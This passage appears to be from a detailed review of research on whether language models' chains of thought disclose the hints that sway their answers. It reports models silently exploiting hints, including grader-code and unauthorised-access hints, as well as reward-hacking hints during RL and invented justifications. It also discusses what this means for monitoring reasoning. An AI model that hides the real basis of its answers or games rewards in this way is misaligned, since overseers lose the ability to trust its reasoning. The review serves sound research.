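| A black square marks the option, as it marked the right answers in earlier examples | 12.9% | 25.2% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| The same with a white square | 8.2% | 22.2% | 14.6% | 2.3% |
| A long argument supports the option | 10.5% | 34.1% | 15.1% | 0% |
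| An earlier example gives the option as the answer to the same question | 9.5% | 25.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| The conversation shows the model already giving that answer | 9.2% | 6.4% | 21.7% | 0% |
| The user doubts the model's first answer and asks "Are you sure?" | 4.5% | 0% | 22.4% | 0% |

R1 disclosed its switches more often than V3 for every hint except the last, and it followed every hint except the professor's less often. Both differences reduce undisclosed switching. With the black square, R1 switched without disclosing it in about 10% of answers, compared with 20% for V3. With the professor, the rates were about 8% for R1 and 14% for V3.

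The other two reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ-32B-Preview, disclosed the professor's influence 68% and 47% of the time. The highest rate among ordinary models was 13%. Telling ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning made no significant difference.

A model could score well on this test by attributing its answers to hints indiscriminately. Chua and Evans told their judge not to count a mere mention of the hint, and also checked how often claims of influence were true. When R1's reasoning cited the professor's hint as an influence, the hint had switched the answer 63% of the time. For the Gemini reasoning model, the figure was 24%. In the remaining cases, the model had given the same answer without the hint, so an admission isn't reliable proof of influence either. R1 still did much better than V3 on a score that combines unacknowledged influence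 and false claims of influence (61 against 12 out of 100 for the professor hint).

Chua and Evans suspect that the difference comes from training. Developers usually train ordinary models with a reward model, which scores the whole response by how much people would like it. The reward model may give a lower score to a response that shows a lot of hesitation, or in which the model says it changed its answer because of a professor's opinion. Most of R1's reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer, so R1 was under less pressure to leave such things out. Writing the hint down may even help, because the model can then weigh the professor's opinion against the other evidence.

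To test part of this explanation, they collected pairs of R1 responses that gave the same answer to the same question, only one of which disclosed the hint. They asked GPT-4o to score how well each response followed the user's instructions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4o scored the response that didn't disclose the hint higher in 74% of the pairs with a professor hint, with a margin of error of 17 points. That response was also usually shorter, so a penalty for length would discourage disclosure too. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was a substitute for the reward models that developers used. R1's distilled versions also disclosed some hints, though the smaller ones did so less often, so a model can apparently learn to disclose hints by imitating R1's text.

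### Why Chen and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion

Chen and colleagues tested R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used six kinds of hint: another person's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a visual pattern, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, the code of an automatic grader, and an answer obtained through unauthorised access to a system. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it about 25% of the time on average, and R1 about 39%.

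Both models disclosed hints less often in the cases where disclosure would be most useful for monitoring. For the grader and unauthorised-access hints, which involve something like cheating, the disclosure rate fell to 20% for Claude and 29% for R1. In relative terms, Claude's rate was also 44% lower on GPQA than on the easier MMLU, and R1's was 32% lower. A hint lets the model answer a hard question without working through it, so harder questions need not force more of its thinking into the text. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that disclosed it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

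Chen and colleagues also tested whether more reinforcement learning would make a model disclose hints more often. They trained a model on difficult mathematics and coding problems and rewarded only its final answers. Disclosure rose at first, then levelled off at about 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

In a separate experiment, models were trained on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and choosing that answer earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint almost every time, but in most of the training environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. Young (2026) concludes in *Lie to Me* that rewarding only the outcome leads to written reasoning that doesn't match what the model does.

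*Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports a similar pattern. A model was trained on sums that came with hints, and 75% of the hints were right, so it could score about 75% by following them without doing any arithmetic. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them. This complicates Chua and Evans's explanation, because although rewarding only the answer may remove a reason to leave hints out, it doesn't reward the model for disclosing them.

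The two studies agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. R1's well-known 59% is the highest of Chua and Evans's seven rates for it, and the simple average of the seven is about 25%, which is lower than Chen and colleagues' 39%. Chua and Evans mainly compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, and even 25% is a large improvement on V3's average of just over 1%. Chen and colleagues ask whether a person could rely on the text to rule out hidden influences, and 39% is poor for that purpose. Barez and colleagues take the same view of the 59%, pointing out that R1 didn't mention the professor in the other 41% of cases.

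A low disclosure rate is also less of a problem when the behaviour occurs often. Suppose a model discloses a shortcut 25% of the time, independently on each occasion. Someone who reads ten chains of thought in which it took the shortcut has a 94% chance of seeing at least one admission. At a rate of 2%, the chance is only 18%. If the model takes the shortcut only once, at a moment that matters, the reader has to rely on a single chain of thought. This fits Chen and colleagues' conclusion that monitoring can help developers notice bad behaviour during training and testing, but can't rule it out.

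### Newer models, newer hints

*Lie to Me*, from March 2026, repeats the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Young used the same six categories of hint and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. The models switched about 10,300 answers in response to the five text-based hints. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in each case depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other language models.

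| Model | Follows | Discloses (Claude's judgement) | Discloses (second method) | Follows silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 45% | 68% | 99% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 75% | 95% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 56% | 67% | 16% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 34% | 81% | 72% | 6% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22% | 40% | 37% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20% | 73% | 91% | 5% |

The last column combines the hint-following rate with Claude's judgement, and is approximate because the hint-following rate also covers the visual hint. It shows why the hint-following and disclosure rates need to stay separate. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest disclosure rate of the 12 models and Qwen3.5-27B had a much higher one, but both followed about 14% of hints without disclosing them, because Qwen followed twice as many hints overall.

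R1 disclosed 75% of its switches in Young's study, nearly double the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young gives several possible reasons. His hints were more explicit, and the one about unauthorised access told the model to use the information, which makes it natural to mention. The online service he used may also have supplied an updated version of R1, and his judge may have accepted more responses as disclosure. So the higher figure isn't good evidence that models have improved since 2025. Comparisons within the study are safer, and in both model families the newer model disclosed a larger share of its switches. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale disclosed 90%, compared with 75% for R1, and Qwen3.5-27B disclosed 68%, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B.

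The choice of judge affects the ranking of the hints. Claude judged that models disclosed the professor hint 54% of the time and the unauthorised-access hint 79%. Young suggests that models find it harder to acknowledge deferring to a person than breaking a rule. But under the second method, the professor hint had the highest disclosure rate of any hint, at 97%. Models evidently mentioned the professor nearly always, and the two methods differed on whether a mention counted as disclosure. Young's explanation therefore depends on accepting Claude's stricter standard.

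Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is right. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints in 94.6% of cases but helpful ones in fewer than 2%. Most hint tests use wrong answers, so they may miss much of the unacknowledged influence of correct hints.

People who see only the final response are much less likely to learn about the hint. When models switched their answers, Young's rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, though a short final response leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

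In real use, prompts seldom state the answer outright. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested subtler influences on 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. Each prompt asked about a matter of judgement, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included information about the user's leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a simulated tool call.

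Averaged over the models, 43% to 58% of answers matched the user's leanings, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues counted a chain of thought as disclosure only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer. Every model disclosed this less often with raw material than with a summary, and less often with tool output than with the user's message. On every model, answers that matched the user's leanings without disclosure were 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool output than with the user's message. This matters because models working as agents get much of their information from tools.

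Some of these answers might have matched the user's leanings by coincidence. To reduce this problem, Gema and colleagues included a case only if the model hadn't taken a firm position on the same question when it wasn't given the information. This condition is looser than requiring a switch from one multiple-choice option to another.

They also asked a capable language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to spot tailored answers. It did moderately well, scoring 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the chain of thought as well as the answer and the rest of the conversation improved its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the information came from the user, and had no clear effect when it came from a tool.

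### Asking or training a model to disclose hints

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that they mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of trials. R1 did so in 32.3%. Both figures include trials where the model ignored the hint, so they don't measure how often models disclose hints they used. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but models given the same instruction in a control without hints still reported one 68% of the time. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points and increased how often models followed hints by 24 points.

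Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint. They said yes more than 99% of the time, which Mehta takes as a sign that they had deliberately left it out. But the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have found it by rereading the question.

Gema and colleagues also had mixed results with instructions. When they told models to attribute each piece of information to its source, the gap between tool output and user messages narrowed on seven of the 15 models. On four of those seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models silently followed the user's message more often.

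Training can make a model better at disclosing a hint's influence without changing how often it follows hints. The method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* rewards reasoning that lets a second model work out what the first would have answered without the hint, but doesn't penalise the first model for following it. On GPT-OSS-120B, this training raised the second model's score at detecting a hint's influence by 35 points. The improvement didn't carry over to hints that argue against an option, so the model may have learned to report particular kinds of influence rather than influence in general.

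*CRoS* (2026), which describes another training method, includes an example of models that give the same answers with different reasoning. Seven models correctly answer 1 to a number-sequence problem, and all seven switch to 0 when a hint suggests it. For most of them, the reasoning contains an invented justification for 0, while for two it states that the hint was used.

### Is silent reasoning idle reasoning?

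The main objection to these tests comes from Zaman and Srivastava. They accept that models often don't mention the hints, and in their own tests of three small models, at least 80% of the switches went undisclosed. But they argue that this shows the explanation is incomplete, not that the model ignored its reasoning, because no short text can list everything that affected an answer.

They tested this by replacing reasoning that didn't disclose the hint with three dots. If the reasoning had no effect on the answer, the model would still have picked the hinted option. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with black-square hints. In a smaller set of tests on larger models, including the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the answer changed in up to 72% of cases with the same kind of hint.

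They also found that the balance of direct and indirect effects depended on the hint. Metadata that revealed an answer mostly affected the small models' answers directly, which fits the idea that these models wrote reasoning to match an answer the hint had already determined. Black squares mostly affected answers through the reasoning. The reasoning Qwen3-32B wrote after seeing the metadata made the hinted answer less likely. A single label such as "unfaithful" therefore covers reasoning that passed on the hint's effect, had no effect, or counteracted the hint.

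Zaman and Srivastava's argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and measured how often at least one disclosed the hint. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, this reached nearly 90% with 16 samples, which they take as evidence that models leave the hint out for brevity. But a model that discloses the hint at random only 13% of the time would also produce at least one disclosure in 16 samples about 89% of the time. They reply that random disclosure should rise with more samples for every kind of hint, whereas it stayed almost flat for metadata and black squares. But it would also stay almost flat if the chance of disclosing those hints in each sample were close to zero. Users also normally see only one chain of thought, which may not disclose the hint even if another sample would.

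Barez and colleagues reply that leaving out an important cause misleads the reader even if the rest of the text had an effect. They ask only for the factors that decided the answer, not for every internal calculation. They also cite research showing that some reasoning starts from the hint. A model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote a derivation that ended in 4. An analysis of its activations showed that it had worked backwards, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether a model did this or whether the hint changed a genuine calculation along the way, which is one reason researchers also train probes to detect hint-following.

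The objection and the reply are both right, because they concern different questions. As Zaman and Srivastava argue, when a model doesn't mention a hint, that is weak evidence about whether its reasoning guided the answer. A 25% disclosure rate therefore doesn't mean that 75% of the reasoning was post-hoc rationalisation. But the omission still matters to readers who want to know why the model gave its answer, as Barez and colleagues argue, because they can't tell from the reasoning that the answer would have been different without the hint.

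Hint tests also involve a simple kind of influence, since a model can adopt a suggested answer without a long calculation and so doesn't need to write the suggestion down. Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on long tasks, where a model does need to write out its work. A model's failure to mention a professor's opinion is therefore weak evidence that it could carry out a complicated plan without mentioning it.

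## The Sheffield study: following confidence in the answer step by step

Lewis-Lim and colleagues at the University of Sheffield tested whether models disclose their use of hints and, in the same models, measured whether the reasoning guides the answer. To measure guidance, they recorded each model's confidence in its final answer after every reasoning step. That confidence should be high from the start if the model settled on its answer in advance, and should rise along the way if the model needs its reasoning to reach the answer.

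### The method's origin in Chain-of-Probe

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced this way of tracking confidence in *Chain-of-Probe*. Despite the name, their method uses forced answers rather than a trained classifier. They added the words "So, the answer is (" before the first sentence of a model's reasoning and again after each sentence, and read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. Each time, they then deleted the added words and let the model continue, so the measurement didn't disturb the reasoning the way a planted mistake does.

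The Sheffield study counted a model as answering early if the same option ranked highest at every check, including the one before any reasoning. Four chat models of the time (Vicuna 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) answered early on 43% to 52% of MMLU questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of more difficult tasks, the range was only 12% to 26%.

The models were more accurate when they answered early. Llama 2 70B got 86% of MMLU questions right when its choice never changed, and 39% when it did. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to difficulty, since models settle early on questions that are easy for them and change their answers more on the rest, so the gap doesn't show that reasoning did harm. Reasoning generally corrected more errors than it introduced.

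Tracking confidence can also reveal the effect of a sentence that doesn't change the final choice. In one example, a model had to say what a demonstration of the phases of the moon should include. It correctly chose "the moon, the sun, and Earth", but its confidence in that option fell sharply after it wrote, wrongly, that the phases come from the gravitational relationship between the Earth and the moon. That claim better fits the option "the moon and Earth". A test that recorded only the first and last answers could have missed the drop.

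### Eight models and nine sets of questions

Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of model:

- instruction-tuned: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Llama-8B-Instruct
- RL-trained: Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B
- distilled: R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B

The researchers mostly chose soft-reasoning questions, which depend more on knowledge and judgement than on formal steps, because Sprague and colleagues had found that a chain of thought helps little with them. The largest sets were CommonsenseQA, which includes the revolving-door question, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require unstated steps. Three sets came from MuSR, which covers murder mysteries, object placement and team allocation. Three more came from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and the last was GPQA, the graduate-level science test. All the questions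 were multiple-choice.

The prompt told each model to leave a blank line between steps, which gave the researchers places to cut. At each cut they added an instruction to answer on the basis of the reasoning so far. Let *P* be the prompt, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ the steps of the reasoning, and *A* the answer the model gave at the end. The confidence after *i* steps is

*c*ᵢ = *C*(*A* | *P*, *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ).

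The function *C* considers only the tokens for the listed options. If the model gives option *j* a raw score of *z*ⱼ, then

*C*(*A*) = exp(*z* of *A*) / sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all the options,

so the confidences of the options add up to 1. The series *c*₀, *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ is the confidence trajectory, and *c*₀ is the confidence before any reasoning.

Suppose a model ends up answering "bank" to the revolving-door question. Its confidence in that answer might start at 0.50, rise to 0.60 after a remark that such doors slow people down, and reach 0.95 after a remark about cash. That rise counts as guidance, even if "bank" was the most likely answer throughout. If the model's confidence had been 0.95 from start to finish, the reasoning would have contributed little.

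Because *A* is the model's final choice, nearly every trajectory should end high, so the useful information is in where it starts and how it rises. Lewis-Lim and colleagues read a flat trajectory as a sign of post-hoc rationalisation, and clear changes as a sign that the model is using its reasoning, even if the reasoning doesn't improve the answer. They don't treat a flat trajectory as proof of unfaithfulness, since a model may accurately describe how it reached an answer without the description affecting that answer.

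### How often reasoning changed the answer

On average, the answer a model was forced to give before any reasoning differed from its final answer in 65% of cases for the distilled models, 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the RL-trained models.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models rely heavily on their reasoning, and note that these models frequently corrected an initial mistake. The instruction-tuned models often matched the distilled models' final accuracy while changing their answers far less. The RL-trained models changed their answers about as rarely as the instruction-tuned ones, but more often arrived at a correct answer when they did. In the published abstract, they write that instruction-tuned and reasoning models often use the chain of thought "post-hoc".

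That conclusion is reasonable for the average soft-reasoning question in the study, but the averages cover very different tasks. On the LSAT's analytical reasoning section, reasoning raised both RL-trained models' accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, so it must have changed more than half of their answers there.

### Flat trajectories and late jumps

The trajectories mostly fit the change rates. Instruction-tuned models had nearly flat trajectories on most tasks. Their confidence moved more on GPQA, though often without leading to a better answer. This agrees with the finding in *Chain-of-Probe* that reasoning makes less difference on easier questions.

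In the distilled models, confidence in the final answer clearly rose, often in a sharp jump near the end of the reasoning, and frequently at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this to suggest that the model needed the entire chain of thought to reach its answer.

The two RL-trained models differed. Qwen3-32B's confidence trajectories were mostly flat, except on GPQA, and looked much like an instruction-tuned model's. QwQ-32B's confidence shifted more, even when its answer stayed the same. It may have been weighing the options and returning to its first choice, an effect that simply counting changed answers would miss. Even the flatter trajectories tended to drift slightly upwards, as the reasoning reinforced the answer the model already favoured.

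The late jump in confidence may show only that the model can copy an answer already stated in its text. The last step of a chain of thought often states the answer, as in the worked example in *Chain-of-Probe*, which ends "So, the answer is (A)." Garcia found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed a wrong last line 98% of the time. A jump before the text names any option would be better evidence that the reasoning steps produced the answer.

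A rise in confidence also doesn't show that the model followed the argument. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) tested models on finished chains of thought with the sentences in random order. Accuracy stayed close to its level with the sentences in the right order, in every combination of model and dataset. Shuffling all the words reduced accuracy substantially. The text therefore seems to have helped more through the content of individual sentences than through the order of the steps. This is still guidance, because the text affects the answer, but it isn't step-by-step deduction.

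The published curves are also averages, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues computed after stretching or compressing every trajectory to the same length. If confidence jumps at a different point on each question, the average will rise gradually. A flat average can result from rises on some questions and falls on others.

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, applied the method to 18 models that read images as well as text. The models often favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within its first few steps. The researchers also cut the reasoning off at different points and measured accuracy. On mathematics problems with diagrams, models trained to reason became steadily more accurate as they kept more of their reasoning, while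 instruction-tuned models improved only slightly. On school science questions, most models were already accurate with very little reasoning. The RL-trained models in the Sheffield study may likewise have seemed to make little use of their reasoning partly because they could easily answer most of the questions directly.

### Would random guessing also give 65%?

The change rate depends on the first forced answer as much as on the reasoning. If a model's first answer is a blind guess, its final answer will usually be different, whatever role the reasoning played. Lewis-Lim and colleagues don't compare their 65% with the rate that guessing would produce, but the accuracy figures in their appendix allow the comparison.

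Suppose a question has *k* options and the first answer is a random guess, unrelated to the final answer. Whichever option the model ends up choosing, the guess had a 1 in *k* chance of landing on it. The probability that the two answers differ is therefore

1 − 1/*k*,

which is 50% with two options, 75% with four and 80% with five. This doesn't depend on how accurate the final answer is.

The table compares these rates with the accuracy of the three distilled models. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy of the forced answer without reasoning, then the accuracy with reasoning.

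| Questions | Options | Answers that would change after a random guess | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 80% | 20%, 66% | 20%, 71% | 19%, 86% |
| StrategyQA | 2 | 50% | 48%, 59% | 47%, 65% | 47%, 78% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 3 | 67% | 28%, 62% | 25%, 62% | 22%, 89% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 2 | 50% | 52%, 62% | 45%, 61% | 61%, 69% |
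| MuSR, object placement | about 4 | about 75% | 19%, 46% | 24%, 45% | 53%, 54% |
| LSAT, analytical reasoning | 5 | 80% | 23%, 51% | 20%, 53% | 37%, 80% |
| LSAT, logical reasoning | 5 | 80% | 18%, 54% | 21%, 50% | 79%, 85% |
| LSAT, reading comprehension | 5 | 80% | 17%, 62% | 17%, 64% | 86%, 86% |
| GPQA | 4 | 75% | 23%, 60% | 22%, 54% | 38%, 61% |

Without reasoning, the two smaller models scored close to chance on all nine sets. If a model guessed its first answer every time, its average change rate would be about 71% weighting each set equally, or about 65% weighting each question equally. The reported rate is also 65%, about what random first answers would produce. The largest model's first answers weren't random on every set, but guessing could explain nearly all of the change rate for the two smaller models.

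Initial guessing would also look like self-correction. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess is wrong 80% of the time. If R1-Distill-Qwen-32B guessed at first and then got 86% right, about 69% of its answers (86% of 80%) would change from wrong to right, even if its reasoning hadn't overturned an earlier conclusion.

It would also produce rising trajectories. If the first forced answer is unrelated to the question and the final answers are spread evenly over the *k* options, the average starting confidence in the final answer is 1/*k*, so confidence is almost bound to rise.

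Chance-level accuracy has two possible explanations. The model may not have the answer until it reasons, in which case the change rate reflects reliance on the reasoning. Or it may already have the answer, or most of what it needs to reach it, but fail to express it when it must give a single letter immediately. Forced answers would then make the model look more dependent on its reasoning than it is.

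R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's results suggest that the forced answer failed on some tests. Without reasoning, the model scored 86% on LSAT reading comprehension, so it can sometimes answer well immediately. Yet it scored only 19% on CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday matters such as where to find a revolving door. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same family and size, scored 87% on those questions without reasoning. Similarly, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 20%, while Llama-8B-Instruct scored 74%. It seems unlikely that training on R1's reasoning removed so much everyday knowledge, especially since the distilled models' scores recovered once they had written their reasoning.

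The average also combines very different change rates for this model. On CommonsenseQA, its accuracy rose from 19% to 86%, so at least 67% of its answers changed. On LSAT reading comprehension, it was wrong 14% of the time both before and after reasoning. When an answer changes, either the old or the new one must be wrong, so at most 28% of its answers changed. On that test, the distilled model may have changed its answers no more often than an instruction-tuned one.

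*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the way researchers force an answer can be a problem. Forced answers were less accurate than probes for the smallest distilled versions of R1, and the paper suggests that stopping the reasoning abruptly puts these models in a situation they weren't trained on. The comparison leaves out GPQA because the smaller models' choices "collapsed" on such hard questions. If a model's forced answers collapse onto one letter, it will score near chance and also appear to change its answer often.

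Skipping the long reasoning doesn't always make a distilled model less accurate. *AdaptThink* (2025) gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B an empty reasoning section and let it write out its solution. The model was about as accurate as with full reasoning on the easier mathematics problems, and slightly more accurate on the very easiest. It can therefore manage without a long chain of thought, at least when it can answer with more than a letter. The steps in its written solution may have made up for the missing reasoning.

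Practice at answering without reasoning may also affect the comparison between distilled and RL-trained models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-32B learned to answer both with and without long reasoning. In the mode without it, the model answers directly after an empty reasoning section (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026), so it has practice at giving immediate answers. The distilled models had less practice, because about three quarters of the samples DeepSeek used to train them were reasoning problems. But practice can't be the whole explanation, because QwQ-32B has no mode for answering without reasoning and still scored 84% on CommonsenseQA that way.

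Some of the reliance on reasoning is probably real. Without reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 37% on LSAT analytical reasoning and 38% on GPQA. Both scores are well above chance, so its forced answers carried some information, and reasoning still added 43 and 23 points. On CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and team allocation, the same model started at or below chance and finished between 78% and 89%. Much of that change is more likely due to a failure of the forced answer. For the two smaller models, accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish real reliance from a failure of the forced answer.

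The 65% therefore shows that the distilled models' immediate and final answers often differ, probably both because the models rely on their reasoning and because some forced answers failed. It doesn't show that they depend on their reasoning two and a half times as much as other models. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also report that distilled models generally started with their confidence spread more widely over the options, which they interpret as greater initial uncertainty, but this measure comes from the same forced answers. More informative checks would test whether the first answers cluster on one letter, whether a different wording improves them, and whether a probe can find the right answer in the model's activations. The example prompts in the study's appendix don't include the instruction that forced the answer, so its wording is hard to assess.

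### Professor and metadata hints

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested disclosure on CommonsenseQA and GPQA with two biased hints, each pointing to a randomly chosen option. One was the Stanford professor's opinion, placed after the question. The other was a block of code-like metadata, placed before the question, that included a field with an answer. In one example, the question is in which Spanish-speaking North American country a person can get a great cup of coffee, and the metadata points to "mildred's coffee shop" instead of Mexico.

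They ran the paired-prompt test with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The scores below are disclosure rates with Chen and colleagues' correction for chance.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, metadata | CommonsenseQA, professor | GPQA, metadata | GPQA, professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1% | 2% | 1% | 11% |
| Llama-8B-Instruct | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 40% | 44% | 42% |
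| QwQ-32B | 72% | 42% | 33% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2% | 42% | 0% | 46% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7% | 34% | 0% | 51% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 41% | 33% | 17% | 43% |

The instruction-tuned models almost never disclosed a hint, in line with Chua and Evans's results for ordinary models. The distilled and RL-trained models disclosed the professor hint at similar rates, between 33% and 51%. They differed on the metadata hint, which the two small distilled models disclosed at most 7% of the time, compared with 33% to 72% for the RL-trained models.

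Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that models disclose direct suggestions, such as the professor's opinion, more readily than less obvious metadata. That was true of the two small distilled models. But on CommonsenseQA both RL-trained models disclosed the metadata far more often than the professor's opinion, so the type of hint has no fixed effect on disclosure. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores 42% for faithfulness with one hint and 2% with another on the same questions, so it is also hard to describe a model's faithfulness with a single percentage.

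### Guidance without disclosure, and disclosure without guidance

The study's central finding comes from combining the hints with the trajectories. If a hint determines the answer directly, the model should be confident in the hinted option before it writes anything. Lewis-Lim and colleagues expected this pattern when the reasoning didn't mention the hint, because the reasoning would then only justify an answer the model already had.

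In the RL-trained models, confidence in the hinted option was high from the start and stayed fairly stable. But it was also flat when the reasoning openly acknowledged the hint, as in QwQ-32B's answers to GPQA questions. In these cases, the reasoning revealed the hint's influence but apparently had little effect on the answer.

The small distilled models showed the reverse. When R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed a hint on CommonsenseQA without disclosing it, its confidence in the hinted option started lower and rose as it reasoned. R1-Distill-Llama-8B behaved similarly. Their reasoning seemed to lead them towards the hinted answer without giving the hint as a reason. As with the other kind of model, the trajectories looked much the same when these models disclosed the hint.

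Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that guidance and disclosure are separate properties, and that definitions of faithfulness based only on causal dependence are inadequate. Such a definition would credit R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for reasoning that omits the reason for its answer, and penalise QwQ-32B for reasoning that states it.

The evidence is better for QwQ-32B than for the distilled models. QwQ-32B's forced answers were well above chance on both sets of questions, so a high starting confidence probably means that it favoured the hinted option from the start. But the flat trajectories average only cases where the model ended up following the hint, so they leave out any where its reasoning led it to reject the hint. In Zaman and Srivastava's tests, the reasoning that Qwen3-32B wrote after seeing metadata made the hinted answer less likely.

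R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's rising trajectories may be misleading for the same reason as its change rate. Without reasoning, it scored 20% on CommonsenseQA, the same as guessing. If its forced answers don't indicate which option it is already likely to choose, its confidence in the hinted option will look low at the start even if the hint has already determined its final answer. Part of the rise could then be due to the last step, where the text names that option.

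However, the general claim doesn't depend only on these trajectories. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of undisclosed hints by swapping texts between prompts, so their result doesn't require an answer forced before any reasoning to be sound.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that models which started with a strong belief mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, which is the usual sign of post-hoc reasoning. But unfaithful reasoning was more likely when models started with a weak belief, so post-hoc and unfaithful reasoning don't always occur together.

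### Why distilled models might rely more on reasoning

Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training data. They cite research by Ruis and colleagues, who found that language models draw on examples of procedures in their training data when they reason, and on specific facts when they answer factual questions. R1's chains of thought are full of procedures, such as checking each option in turn. A model trained to imitate them may learn to apply procedures to a wide range of questions, including ones that other models answer from memory.

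They also point out that the distilled models had no further training on human preferences. Such training can reward reasoning for how it looks to people, so without it the models may use their reasoning mainly to work towards an answer.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues acknowledge that both ideas are hypotheses, and the study doesn't test either. Testing them would require models that differ only in whether they received procedural examples or preference training. The distilled models also differ from the others in how much training they have had in answering directly, which could produce the same change rates even if they don't need reasoning more than the others do.

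The study didn't test DeepSeek-R1, and it is unclear what these explanations predict for it. R1 had several rounds of training that its distilled versions lacked, including some on human preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that preference rewards applied only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the model's final round of reinforcement learning. So R1 might resemble QwQ-32B, its own distilled versions or neither. The 65% figure covers only three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, not the 671-billion-parameter R1 whose reasoning they learned to imitate.

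The RL-trained group is also small, with two 32-billion-parameter models from the same developer, and their trajectories already differ from each other. Lewis-Lim and colleagues add that their hints test for one kind of unfaithfulness, though other kinds may occur in ordinary use, and that multiple-choice questions may not represent long tasks such as planning or software engineering. The method also suits short answers best, because it reads confidence from a single token. Wang and colleagues note that even a number like 100 can take several tokens, which makes the model's confidence in it harder to define.

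## Predicting the answer from a model's activations before it reasons

Forcing a model to answer may not reveal something it has already worked out, as probably happened with some distilled models in the Sheffield study. Probes avoid this problem by predicting the answer directly from the model's activations. If a probe can do this before the reasoning starts, the reasoning may be post-hoc rationalisation. But the model may only be leaning towards that answer, and the reasoning could still change it.

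### Activations, probes and steering

A language model's activations are lists of numbers, one for each token at each layer. Each list has a few thousand numbers in the small models that researchers usually probe. To train a probe to predict the model's answers, researchers run the model on hundreds of questions, save its activations at one point in each run and record its eventual answers. They train the probe on some of the questions and test it on the rest. The simplest probes use a direction, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers, that separates cases where the model will answer "yes" from those where it will answer "no".

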